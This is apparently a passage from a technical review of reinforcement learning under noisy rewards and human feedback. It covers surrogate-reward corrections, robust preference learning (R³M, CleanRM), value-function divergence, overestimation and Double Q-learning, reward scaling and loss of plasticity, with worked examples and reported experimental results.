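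Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, derived this correction for any two reward levels, r₊ and r₋. They looked for replacement values, r̂₊ and r̂₋, that have the right average in both cases:

(1 − e₊) r̂₊ + e₊ r̂₋ = r₊

e₋ r̂₊ + (1 − e₋) r̂₋ = r₋

The solution is

r̂₊ = [ (1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋ ] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

r̂₋ = [ (1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊ ] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Surrogate rewards replace the recorded rewards to correct for known error rates. With more than two reward levels, the error rates form a confusion matrix C, whose entries give the probability of recording each level given the correct one. The surrogate rewards are C⁻¹ times the vector of true levels. They average to the correct reward, so the Bellman equation is unchanged on average, and tabular Q-learning provably still converges to the correct values.

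The correction also fixes the rewards in the corridor example, where 10% of ordinary steps earned +1 by mistake. It leaves a recorded 1 unchanged but counts a recorded 0 as −0.11. The average reward for an ordinary step is then 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0, so pacing back and forth earns nothing on average and the agent goes to the goal.

The correction increases the variance of the reward signal. When the grudging trainer means +1, the variance rises from 0.84 to 2.33. In general, the correction divides the variance by (1 − e₊ − e₋)², which makes it 100 times larger if both error rates are 45%. If the rates add up to 1, the formula divides by zero, because the feedback no longer carries any information. However, the correction stretches the difference between the average rewards for good and bad behaviour by the same factor as the noise's standard deviation, so telling them apart is no harder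 than before. The correction helps by removing the shift in the average reward and restoring the right sign if the errors have reversed it.

In CartPole, a simple game, a cart earns +1 for each step it balances a pole, up to 200 steps. If 70% of those rewards become −1, the average is −0.4 per step, and an accurate value function will favour dropping the pole at once. Wang, Liu and Li found that DQN scored 17.2 out of a possible 200 when trained on the corrupted rewards, and 185.8 when trained on surrogate rewards that used the known error rates to correct for the errors.

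They also trained PPO on five Atari games, again with known error rates:

| Game | 10% errors, uncorrected | 10% errors, corrected | 30% errors, uncorrected | 30% errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 1,737 | 538 | 1,669 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 3,967 | 920 | 4,220 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 7,586 | 2,600 | 4,172 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 2,547 | 1,110 | 1,470 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 1,611 | 409 | 728 |

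The published gains are 70.4% at the 10% error rate and 119.8% at 30%. These are increases in the sum of the five raw scores, and Carnival and Phoenix account for over 70% of the increase in both cases. The results table has no PPO scores for correct rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance was recovered.

In practice, nobody knows the error rates in advance. Wang, Liu and Li estimated them by treating the most common reward for each state and action as the true one and counting how often the observed reward differed from it. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so they treated 32 adjacent frames as a single state. The gain with estimated rates, calculated from the printed scores, was 82% at the 10% error rate (the published figure is 84.6%) and 81% at 30%. But at 30%, the Phoenix score did not improve and the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262. *The Distributional Reward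 Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

### Averaging rewards before using them

Surrogate rewards correct the average but increase the scatter. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did the opposite: they left the average alone and reduced the scatter. They trained a second network, R̂(s), to predict the reward by ordinary regression, and used its prediction in the critic's update in place of the reward just received:

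R̂(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

If R̂ is the average of N independent rewards, the variance of the reward term falls to 1/N of its original size.

In experiments on Atari games, A2C trained with zero-mean random error added to every reward. In Breakout, it scored 252 without noise but only 6.9 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4. With a reward estimator, it scored 209.7 at the same noise level. The added noise did not change the average reward, so bias cannot explain the drop, and the recovery points to variance as the cause. At γ = 0.99, this noise alone gives discounted returns a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is large given that no single reward exceeds 1 in standard Atari training. In theory, such noise only slows learning, but here it slowed A2C so much that it learned almost nothing in ten million steps.

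The estimator did not work well in every game. In Pong, where A2C scored about 10 without noise, both versions finished near −20 at the highest noise level, about the same as random play. In Seaquest, the estimator raised the score from 163 to 321, compared with 1,381 without noise. When the rewards were accurate, the estimator scored 8.7% lower on average than the better of two baselines.

Romoff and colleagues also replaced some rewards with 0, to imitate a trainer who sometimes forgets to respond. This scales down the average reward without adding a constant to it. On simulated robots, the estimator made no difference on average when 60% of rewards were missing, and did about 5% worse at 70%. It helped substantially only when at least 90% were missing.

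Averaging makes reward estimates more precise but doesn't remove bias. When Wang, Liu and Li averaged the rewards in CartPole with 70% errors, DQN scored 15.6, because the expected reward per step was still −0.4, which favors dropping the pole. DQN scored 189.3 with surrogate rewards based on estimated error rates, and 195.9 with both methods together.

### The same correction in language models

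Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, applied the idea to language models that learn maths from an automatic checker. Correcting the rewards before GRPO normalises them within each group makes no difference, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and the normalisation cancels both changes. The team therefore inserted the corrected values after normalisation.

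They also proposed a version that needs only the rate ρ at which the checker rejects correct answers. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ and rejected answers a weight of ρ − 1. Suppose the checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. This version avoids dividing by a small number, and its results changed little when they gave it the wrong value of ρ, whereas the surrogate reward did worse when they overestimated the error rates.

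In a harder test, the checker's errors depended on the answer's format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Without a correction, training lowered a small Qwen model's average score on six maths tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. The surrogate reward raised it to 31.2%, and the simpler weights to 31.9%. These gains may not come entirely from cancelling errors, because both corrections also bypass GRPO's usual normalisation. *Rate or Fate?* also predicts that GRPO will still learn in the right direction if the two error rates total less than 1.

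*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested five modified training algorithms, including the simpler weights from Cai and colleagues, on data with genuinely wrong reference answers. The algorithms' learning curves were almost indistinguishable from that of plain GRPO. On AIME, performance began to collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data continued to improve.

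The type of error probably explains the difference. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, the checker always rejects the correct answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer. The reward for other questions is accurate, so a correction based on the average error rate fits neither group.

Models differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those for correct labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science problems, but got worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama. Llama also learned the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones, which suggests it was memorising them.

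### Allowing for random answers

With comparisons, the error affects a choice between two clips, so the correction goes into the formula for predicting that choice. Under the 10% allowance that Christiano and colleagues made, half of the random answers favour clip 1, so the predicted probability P becomes

0.9 P + 0.05

The allowance for wrong labels keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the penalty for any one label to −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. Without the allowance, the penalty has no limit. If the reward model scores the chosen clip 10 points below the other, the penalty is about 10. One careless click on an obvious case could then outweigh many correct labels.

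An allowance for 10% random answers covers only 5% wrong labels, because someone who answers at random is right half the time. If 10% of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example of the risky action, the allowance removes only part of the distortion. It raises the learned value of a gap of 1 from 0.78 to 0.87, and that of a gap of 5 from 2.14 to 2.73. The risky action still appears to have an advantage of 0.8 × 0.87 − 0.2 × 2.73 = +0.15, although its true advantage is −0.2.

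Allowing for too much error causes the opposite problem. Suppose people make no mistakes and choose clip A over clip B 90% of the time. The true reward gap is 2.20, but the adjusted model matches their choices only at P = 0.944, which implies a gap of 2.83. If they choose A more than 95% of the time, no finite gap is large enough, and training keeps pushing the two rewards apart until something else limits it.

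### Treating wrong labels as outliers

A fixed allowance treats every comparison as equally likely to be wrong. R³M, a method introduced by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives each comparison its own correction term, δ:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + δ)))

Here g is the reward model's total for the chosen clip minus its total for the other clip. A positive δ can account for a surprising choice without any change to the reward model. To prevent δ from explaining away every label, the training loss includes a charge of λ|δ|, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The best value of δ is then

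δ = max{ ln(1/λ − 1) − g, 0 }

When λ = 0.5, the logarithm is 0, so δ is 0 for labels that agree with the reward model and equals the size of the contradiction for labels that contradict it.

The effect is easiest to see in the strength with which a single label pulls the reward model towards itself, measured by the slope of the loss:

| Gap in favour of the chosen clip, g | Standard loss | Allowing 10% random answers | R³M with λ = 0.5 |
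|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The random-answer allowance gives almost no influence to labels that strongly contradict the reward model, while R³M only caps their influence. Both methods judge labels against the reward model's current predictions, so when the model assigns high probability to the wrong answer, they may discount the labels that would correct it.

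Bukharin and colleagues proved that R³M can recover the rewards as accurately as if all the labels were right, but only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, a dataset could grow from 10,000 labels with 100 wrong (1%) to a million labels with 1,000 wrong (0.1%). Annotators who always get 10% of comparisons wrong don't meet this condition.

R³M was tested on simulated robots, with a program in place of the human labeller. Such programs, called scripted teachers, became common after B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues. B-Pref's teachers had access to the true reward but could be set to make random mistakes, skip questions, label close cases as equal or base a label mainly on the end of a clip. Before B-Pref, Ibarz and colleagues had deliberately added wrong labels in experiments on Atari games.

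In the R³M experiments, one teacher chose by the Bradley-Terry formula with all reward differences divided by 3, which made its choices more random. On Ant, a four-legged robot, an agent trained on these labels by the standard method earned 53% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, while one trained with R³M earned 66%. Dividing every reward by 3 doesn't change the best policy, so the remaining shortfall probably comes from having too few labels to average out the randomness.

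Another teacher reversed its answers on the comparisons with the largest reward differences. With about 12.5% of labels reversed, the standard method still earned 84% of the full return on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and R³M earned 87%. With about 25% reversed, the standard method earned 9% and R³M earned 21%, so R³M recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

The researchers also applied R³M to language models, using DPO, which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With R³M, the trained model's responses beat the starting model's 64.1% of the time in dialogue, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO, as judged by another language model. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. Each test used 800 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. R³M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary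 labels as outliers. These shares are far below the usual rate of disagreement between annotators, so R³M does not flag most disputed comparisons.

### Using a few clean labels

An algorithm that sees only noisy labels usually cannot distinguish a hard case from a frequently mislabelled one. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a small set of trusted labels. The method applies to single answers that people mark as good or bad, and estimates how often people would mark each answer bad if it were good, and good if it were bad. If nearly all answers of a certain kind are good according to the trusted labels, but 30% of similar answers are bad according to the ordinary labels, the method estimates that about 30% of good answers of that kind get the wrong ordinary label.

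To find each answer's error rates, a network first converts the noisy labels into estimates of the true ones, using the same formula as the surrogate reward. It then adjusts the rates until the answers and their estimated labels are as close as possible to the trusted set. Closeness is measured by optimal transport, the smallest total change needed to turn one distribution into another. The reward model then trains on a loss that corrects for these rates.

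Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean in three datasets and corrupted the rest, with error rates that varied between answers. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
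| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using separate rates for each answer accounts for most of the improvement. CleanRM did not lead on every measure. Its average absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for one competing method. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained entirely on clean labels, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from noisy labels remains.

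Better reward models led to safer language models. After GRPO training with CleanRM, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 79.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, compared with 66.5% when the reward model had no correction. But Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 updates, partly to avoid over-optimising the reward. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the correction would prevent a collapse later in training.

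In these experiments, "clean" means free of the errors that the researchers added. The original labels may also have had errors, and those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. If the trusted labels contain the same systematic error as the others, the method will treat it as correct. For the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the trusted labels would have had to come from someone who could see the hand from another angle.

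### Feedback from error-prone language models

Language models can replace human labellers at much lower cost, but they make mistakes too. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked four models which of two successive states in a simple grid game was closer to the goal. In a version where the agent had to unlock a door, GPT-4 was right 98% of the time, Llama-3 70B 89%, Mixtral 65%, and Llama-3 8B 54%, which is barely better than chance. A scoring network trained on Mixtral's answers was right more often than Mixtral itself, 74% of the time, because errors on similar states partly cancelled out.

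Lin and colleagues rewarded the agent with the change in score from one state to the next, instead of the usual score of its current state. If a language model gives inconsistent answers about which of two states is better, the Bradley-Terry formula assigns them similar scores, so the reward for moving between them is close to 0. The reward is exactly 0 when the answers split evenly, and 2.20 for moving to a state that 90% of the answers prefer.

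With feedback from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, this method learned fastest in the grid games and reached the highest final reward. With the two weaker models, neither approach learned to solve the locked-door versions from a single answer per pair. Lin and colleagues repeated the questions to recover performance, which works if the wrong answers vary. But a labeller that makes the same mistake nine times out of ten produces a reward of 2.20 for the wrong move. In some simulated robot tasks with the weaker models, the usual approach did better than the new one. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of writing a suitable question. For a one-legged hopping robot, they had asked the models to compare its speed in two successive states, although it also had to avoid falling over.

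## Instability in the value function itself

Correcting every label would not guarantee a stable agent, because a value function learns partly from its own estimates, which can go wrong even when every reward is correct. The first example has no noise, which makes it easier to see what noise adds.

### Two states and one weight

In an example Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised in the 1990s, an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of both states is 0. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. Both estimates are therefore correct when w = 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain how value estimates can grow without bound.

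After a step from state 1 to state 2, the target is 0 + γ × 2w and the old estimate is w. The update is therefore

w ← w + α (2γw − w) = w [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

If γ is above 0.5, the factor in square brackets is greater than 1 and every update moves w further from 0. Raising the estimate for state 1 raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much, which also raises the target.

If w starts at 0, it stays there. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and suppose a trainer mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for a single step from state 1. The update sets w to 0.1. All later rewards are correct, but each further update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 of them w is about 1,150. If the values were stored in a table instead, the same mistake would raise the value of state 1 to 0.1 and leave state 2 at 0. Each later update would then cut the error by 10%, leaving less than 0.000003 after 100 updates.

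The mistaken reward only triggers the growth. A starting weight of 0.1 would have the same effect, and neural networks start with random weights. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the same example and describes w = 0 as a repelling equilibrium, meaning that it is the right answer but the updates push the weight away from it. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) makes the more general point that algorithms of this kind can diverge even when every noisy update is replaced by the average update.

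This instability requires the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Function approximation ties both estimates to the same weight, w. Bootstrapping makes the target depend on w too; if the target were the return the agent actually earned, which is 0, each update would multiply w by 0.9. Off-policy data is experience in different proportions from those the evaluated policy would produce.

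The proportion of updates made in each state matters because updates in state 2 shrink w. The estimate there is 2w and the target is γ × 2w, so each update multiplies w by 1 − 4α(1 − γ), or 0.996. About 24 updates in state 2 undo the growth from one update in state 1. An agent that learns from its own steps in order leaves state 1 once and makes all its later updates in state 2, so w shrinks towards 0. If a replay buffer supplies both steps equally often, w still grows whenever γ is above 5/6.

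Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of the ingredients are safe together. That would explain why TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, succeeded with bootstrapping and a neural network, since it learned from its own current play. The rule may not always hold for neural networks, because *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example of divergence with on-policy data.

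Human labels are expensive enough to be worth reusing, which encourages off-policy training and can make the value function less stable. The heavy discounting common with human trainers reduces this risk. At γ = 0.7, the lowest value that Knox and Stone found, w would shrink if the buffer supplied both steps equally often.

DQN has all three ingredients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits its success to experience replay and target networks, which made training stable enough in practice without removing the risk of divergence. In the two-state example, a target network slows the growth of w but doesn't stop it. While the target network's weight stays fixed at w_old, the main network's weight w moves towards 1.98 w_old, so w nearly doubles with each new copy if training between copies lasts long enough.

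Zhang, Yao and Whiteson proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) that a modified target network can restore convergence for several algorithms with linear function approximation if training also penalises large weights. With a penalty of ηw² in the example, the main weight would settle at 1.98 w_old / (1 + η), so it would shrink with each copy if η is above 0.98. A penalty that strong would stabilise training but also introduce some value error, because it would pull correct non-zero values towards 0.

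### How often deep Q-networks diverge

A neural network has far more than one weight, and the extra weights can help. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable parameter to the example, the values first grew and then returned to 0. To test larger networks, they trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. The rewards came from the games, with no added noise.

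The researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond that bound soft divergence. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the same network it is training. Estimates often passed a million before falling back to plausible levels, but none grew without limit. Using a target network, as in the original DQN, made soft divergence much rarer. With double Q-learning, which also corrects for overestimation, the rate was about 10%.

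For plain Q-learning, the rate depended heavily on the settings:

| Change | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten real rewards before bootstrapping, instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% | 67% |
| Replaying steps with large TD errors more often, instead of all steps equally | 52% | 77% |

Some of these settings would amplify noise from human trainers. If each reward has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a discounted sum of ten rewards has an error of about 3σ, so the change that best prevents runaway estimates also increases the noise. Replaying steps with large TD errors looks even riskier with human rewards, because a mistaken reward produces a large TD error and would therefore be replayed more often.

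Runs with soft divergence tended to score lower. A few with value estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, which suggests that the ranking of actions stayed roughly correct despite the inflated estimates.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a bounded form of the same feedback loop. Successive frames of a game look alike, so raising the value of an action in one frame also raises it in the next. The maximum then tends to select that action again, and the target rises with the estimate. If the two values move together exactly, repeated updates on one step with reward r lead to

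Q = r + γQ, so Q = r / (1 − γ)

With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100. This loop alone cannot explain estimates above a million, but it could magnify a trainer's mistake. If a worthless step earned +1 by mistake and the buffer replayed it many times, its estimated value could rise from 0 to nearly 100. Chen and colleagues found that in the game Alien, the action just taken was also the highest-rated action in the next state far more often than chance would predict with 18 available actions.

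Noise seems to make runaway value estimates more likely. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, on three simulated robot tasks and added zero-mean noise to the robots' observations or actions. Under the strongest observation noise, the value estimates for a four-legged runner diverged and training did not recover, but the estimates for a walking humanoid did not diverge. This is only indirect evidence that noisy rewards can trigger divergence, because the experiment added no noise to the rewards, and noisy observations, unlike noisy rewards, hide part of the state from the agent.

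### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

Small errors can still make an agent choose the wrong action. Suppose each Q value in the five-cell corridor has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. At γ = 0.9, a step right from cell 4 is worth 0.19 more than a step left, and the errors reverse the order 9% of the time. In cell 1 the gap is only 0.073, and the errors reverse the order 30% of the time. At γ = 0.99 the gap in cell 1 is 0.0097, and the agent picks the wrong direction 47% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that such reversals also change the experience the agent collects next.

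Q-learning puts the highest action-value estimate into its target, and this maximum can be too high on average even when each estimate is right on average. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5.

With more actions, the excess grows. If m equally good actions have independent normal errors, the probability that all of them fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^m, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the largest error, in standard deviations, is then

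∫ x m φ(x) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. This comes to 0.56 for two actions, 1.03 for four and 1.82 for the 18 joystick actions of an Atari console.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on overestimation when m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to 0. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). The errors can come from any source and do not have to be independent.

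Mean-zero noise in human feedback can therefore bias the values upward. Suppose a trainer's signals have a standard deviation of 1 and the learning rate is a constant 0.1. By the moving-average formula given earlier, each estimate of the next signal has an error of about √(0.1 / 1.9) = 0.23, however long training lasts. The best-looking of 18 worthless actions then appears to be worth 1.82 × 0.23 = 0.42.

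Bootstrapping passes this excess to earlier states and adds to it. Let b be the average overestimate of the Q values, and suppose that every round of updates adds fresh errors of the same size. Each round changes b to γ(b + 0.42). At γ = 0.99, the overestimate is 0.41 after the first round and 0.82 after the second, and it eventually settles at about 41. At γ = 0.9, it settles at about 3.8.

Overestimates usually vary between actions, so they can change the agent's choices. Suppose one action earns 0.3 and ends the episode, while another earns nothing and leads to a state with 18 worthless actions, the highest of which is estimated at 0.42. At γ = 0.9, the second action appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.38, so the agent takes it and earns nothing, even though the trainer's feedback was right on average in every state.

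### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt proposed a remedy in 2010. Double Q-learning keeps two value functions and uses one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it:

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in the next state. The two functions swap roles on randomly chosen steps. If two actions are both worth 0, Q₁ is higher for the one with the more positive error, but Q₂'s error on that action is independent and averages 0. The method can underestimate when the actions differ in value. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and Q₁ is higher for the better one 80% of the time, the average evaluation is 0.8 rather than 1.

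The 2015 version of Double DQN avoids training a second network by using the main network to choose the action and the target network to evaluate it. The target network is an older copy of the main one, so the two tend to make similar errors. If their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, a fraction ρ of the overestimate remains. With 18 actions and ρ = 0.9, the overestimate falls only from 1.82 to 1.64 standard deviations.

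Double DQN still helped considerably on Atari. In the experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its estimates rose sharply, although the rewards were exact and the games deterministic. With the same settings, Double DQN learned much more steadily in both. Its median score over all the games was 114.7% of a human tester's, compared with 93.5% for DQN. This is good evidence that overestimation can cause performance to collapse without any noise in the reward. But it doesn't always cause a collapse. DQN slightly overestimated its values in Pong and still played optimally, and in Centipede switching to Double DQN lowered the score from 63% to 21% of the human level.

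In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two value functions, as in the original Double Q-learning, with separate output layers on a shared network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, raised scores in 47, and gave an aggregate score 31% higher than Double DQN's. Reducing overestimation further did not reliably improve play. Completely separate networks lowered the estimates more, often below the true returns, but the gain in score was only 23%. Also giving each network its own replay buffer cut overestimation again but made performance substantially worse.

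Double Q-learning also cannot remove an error that both value functions share. If both learn from the same reward model and it overrates a behaviour, both will learn the inflated reward.

### Sensitivity to the scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but it may change training a lot. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor's update is proportional to the advantage, so larger rewards act like a tenfold increase in the actor's learning rate unless the optimiser rescales its steps. The critic's squared error grows a hundredfold, and if the actor and critic share layers, the critic's loss can dominate the updates to those layers.

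A reward model's scale can drift, unlike the scale of a game's score, which the rules fix. In an earlier example, random label flips reduced the fitted reward gap between two clips from 2.20 to 1.52. If the labellers then become more careful and the next refit restores the gap to 2.20, rewards on that scale rise by 45% and the critic's old estimates become too low, although the task and the policy are the same.

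The usual response is normalisation, which Christiano and colleagues also applied to their predicted rewards. A program subtracts a running mean μ from each reward and divides the result by a running standard deviation σ. *K-Score* (2026) points out that this causes problems when the reward distribution shifts during learning, as it does whenever the policy changes. An abrupt change in μ or σ also makes the critic's existing predictions wrong.

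PopArt, a method for normalising the critic's targets, avoids that jump by adjusting the last layer of the network at the same time. When the statistics change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the layer's weights w and offset b become

w′ = σw / σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

Suppose the mean moves from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation from 1 to 5. For a state with a predicted value of 12, the normalised output changes from 12 to 0.4. Converting back gives 5 × 0.4 + 10 = 12, so the predicted value stays the same.

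Normalising returns cancels a uniform change of scale or offset, as it did with GRPO. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves this for standard policy-gradient learning. Normalising would not cancel the stray 0.3 per step, because it adds more to long episodes than to short ones.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A value function has to fit new targets whenever the policy improves, and some networks get worse at this as training goes on. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of earlier skills and can also affect TAMER agents.

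In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the effect without reinforcement learning. They trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks, each with a new pair of categories. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

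The same researchers then used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The reward depended on the distance covered and the effort spent. In one version of the experiment, the task stayed the same for 50 million steps. Average performance over 30 runs improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of the network's units were dormant. This is performance collapse in the strict sense, and errors in the reward cannot explain it.

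An L2 penalty, which keeps weights small, reduced the damage but made them too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. The best results came from combining a slight L2 penalty with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values.

PPO trains both a critic and an actor, so the ant's collapse doesn't show which of them failed. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) measured both in six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks, and did so earlier when PPO made more passes over each batch of experience. The paper traced the problem to the actor. In the game Phoenix, the critic's internal features were still varied when the actor's had lost almost all their variety. The policy ended up assigning the same, nearly random action probabilities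 in every state.

PPO has a safeguard that should prevent such abrupt changes. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction, say 10%, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. But the safeguard applies to each state separately, and an update for one state can also change probabilities in others. Suppose only one feature is still active, with a value of 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and an action has a probability of 0.5 in both. An update that raises the probability in state x to the permitted 0.55 also raises it to 0.60 in state y, twice the permitted change. With many varied features, updates for different states interfere less.

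Moalla and colleagues tested this explanation by penalising changes in the actor's features between batches. The penalty kept more units active, and performance no longer collapsed in the games Phoenix and Name This Game. A falling score under PPO is therefore weak evidence of a faulty value function, even when the reward is known to be correct.

The critic became more important when rewards were rare. In Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, the critic's features collapsed before the actor's. Sharing layers between the actor and critic improved results in Phoenix, but made them worse when each reward had a 90% chance of being hidden. A trainer who responds only occasionally gives similarly sparse rewards, whereas a reward model can score every step.

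The loss of plasticity is still not fully understood. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes that it occurs because the data the agent collects and its bootstrapped targets both change during training. In this theory, the network responds to different inputs in increasingly similar ways, and the gradients that drive learning shrink. Giving replayed samples different weights restored gradient size and improved results across several algorithms and tasks.

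Loss of plasticity might also stop noise from averaging out. An average gives early and late samples equal weight, but a network that has become less adaptable may keep too much of what it learned from the early ones. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested a prediction of this mechanism, that methods that preserve plasticity should help more as noise increases, but they did not observe the mechanism directly.

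Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped more as observation noise increased. It also helped with action noise, but the benefit did not grow with the noise. On the easiest task, observation noise left the networks more adaptable, possibly by preventing them from settling too early on simple behaviour. In the hardest settings, runaway value estimates did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity. According to the study's summary, *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) similarly blamed early divergence of the value estimates for failures commonly attributed to overfitting to early data.

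### Predicting values by classification

Most value functions are trained to minimise the squared difference between an estimate and its target. Each target's effect on the update is proportional to this difference, so a target 50 away from the estimate has 100 times the effect of one 0.5 away. A mistaken reward or an inflated bootstrapped estimate can therefore dominate an update.

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) treats value prediction as a classification problem. The network assigns probabilities to bins that cover the range of possible values, and its estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. For a target of 2.3 and bins centred on whole numbers, the simplest scheme puts a probability of 0.7 on bin 2 and 0.3 on bin 3, which averages to 2.3. The scheme that worked best, HL-Gauss, spreads the target over about six neighbouring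 bins in a bell curve.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the target and predicted probabilities. The gradient for each bin's score is the difference between the two probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1, however far the target is from the estimate. R³M similarly caps the influence of a surprising label.

HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error in DQN agents trained on 60 Atari games. When trained for a long time on a fixed set of recorded games, agents using squared error got worse, while those using HL-Gauss generally stayed stable. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the bins but went back to squared error, so it can't be explained by the bins limiting estimates to a fixed range.

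Some of the benefit of training by classification seems to come from coping better with changing targets. In an artificial task, networks had to fit targets whose average rose in stages from 0 to 32, and those trained by classification kept more of their ability to learn. In another test, Farebrother and colleagues took the next action in each target from the recorded data instead of choosing the one with the highest estimate, and most of the advantage of HL-Gauss vanished. They concluded that classification helps networks cope with a changing policy. But this change also removes the maximum, and with it the overestimation bias, so classification may have been helping with that bias instead.

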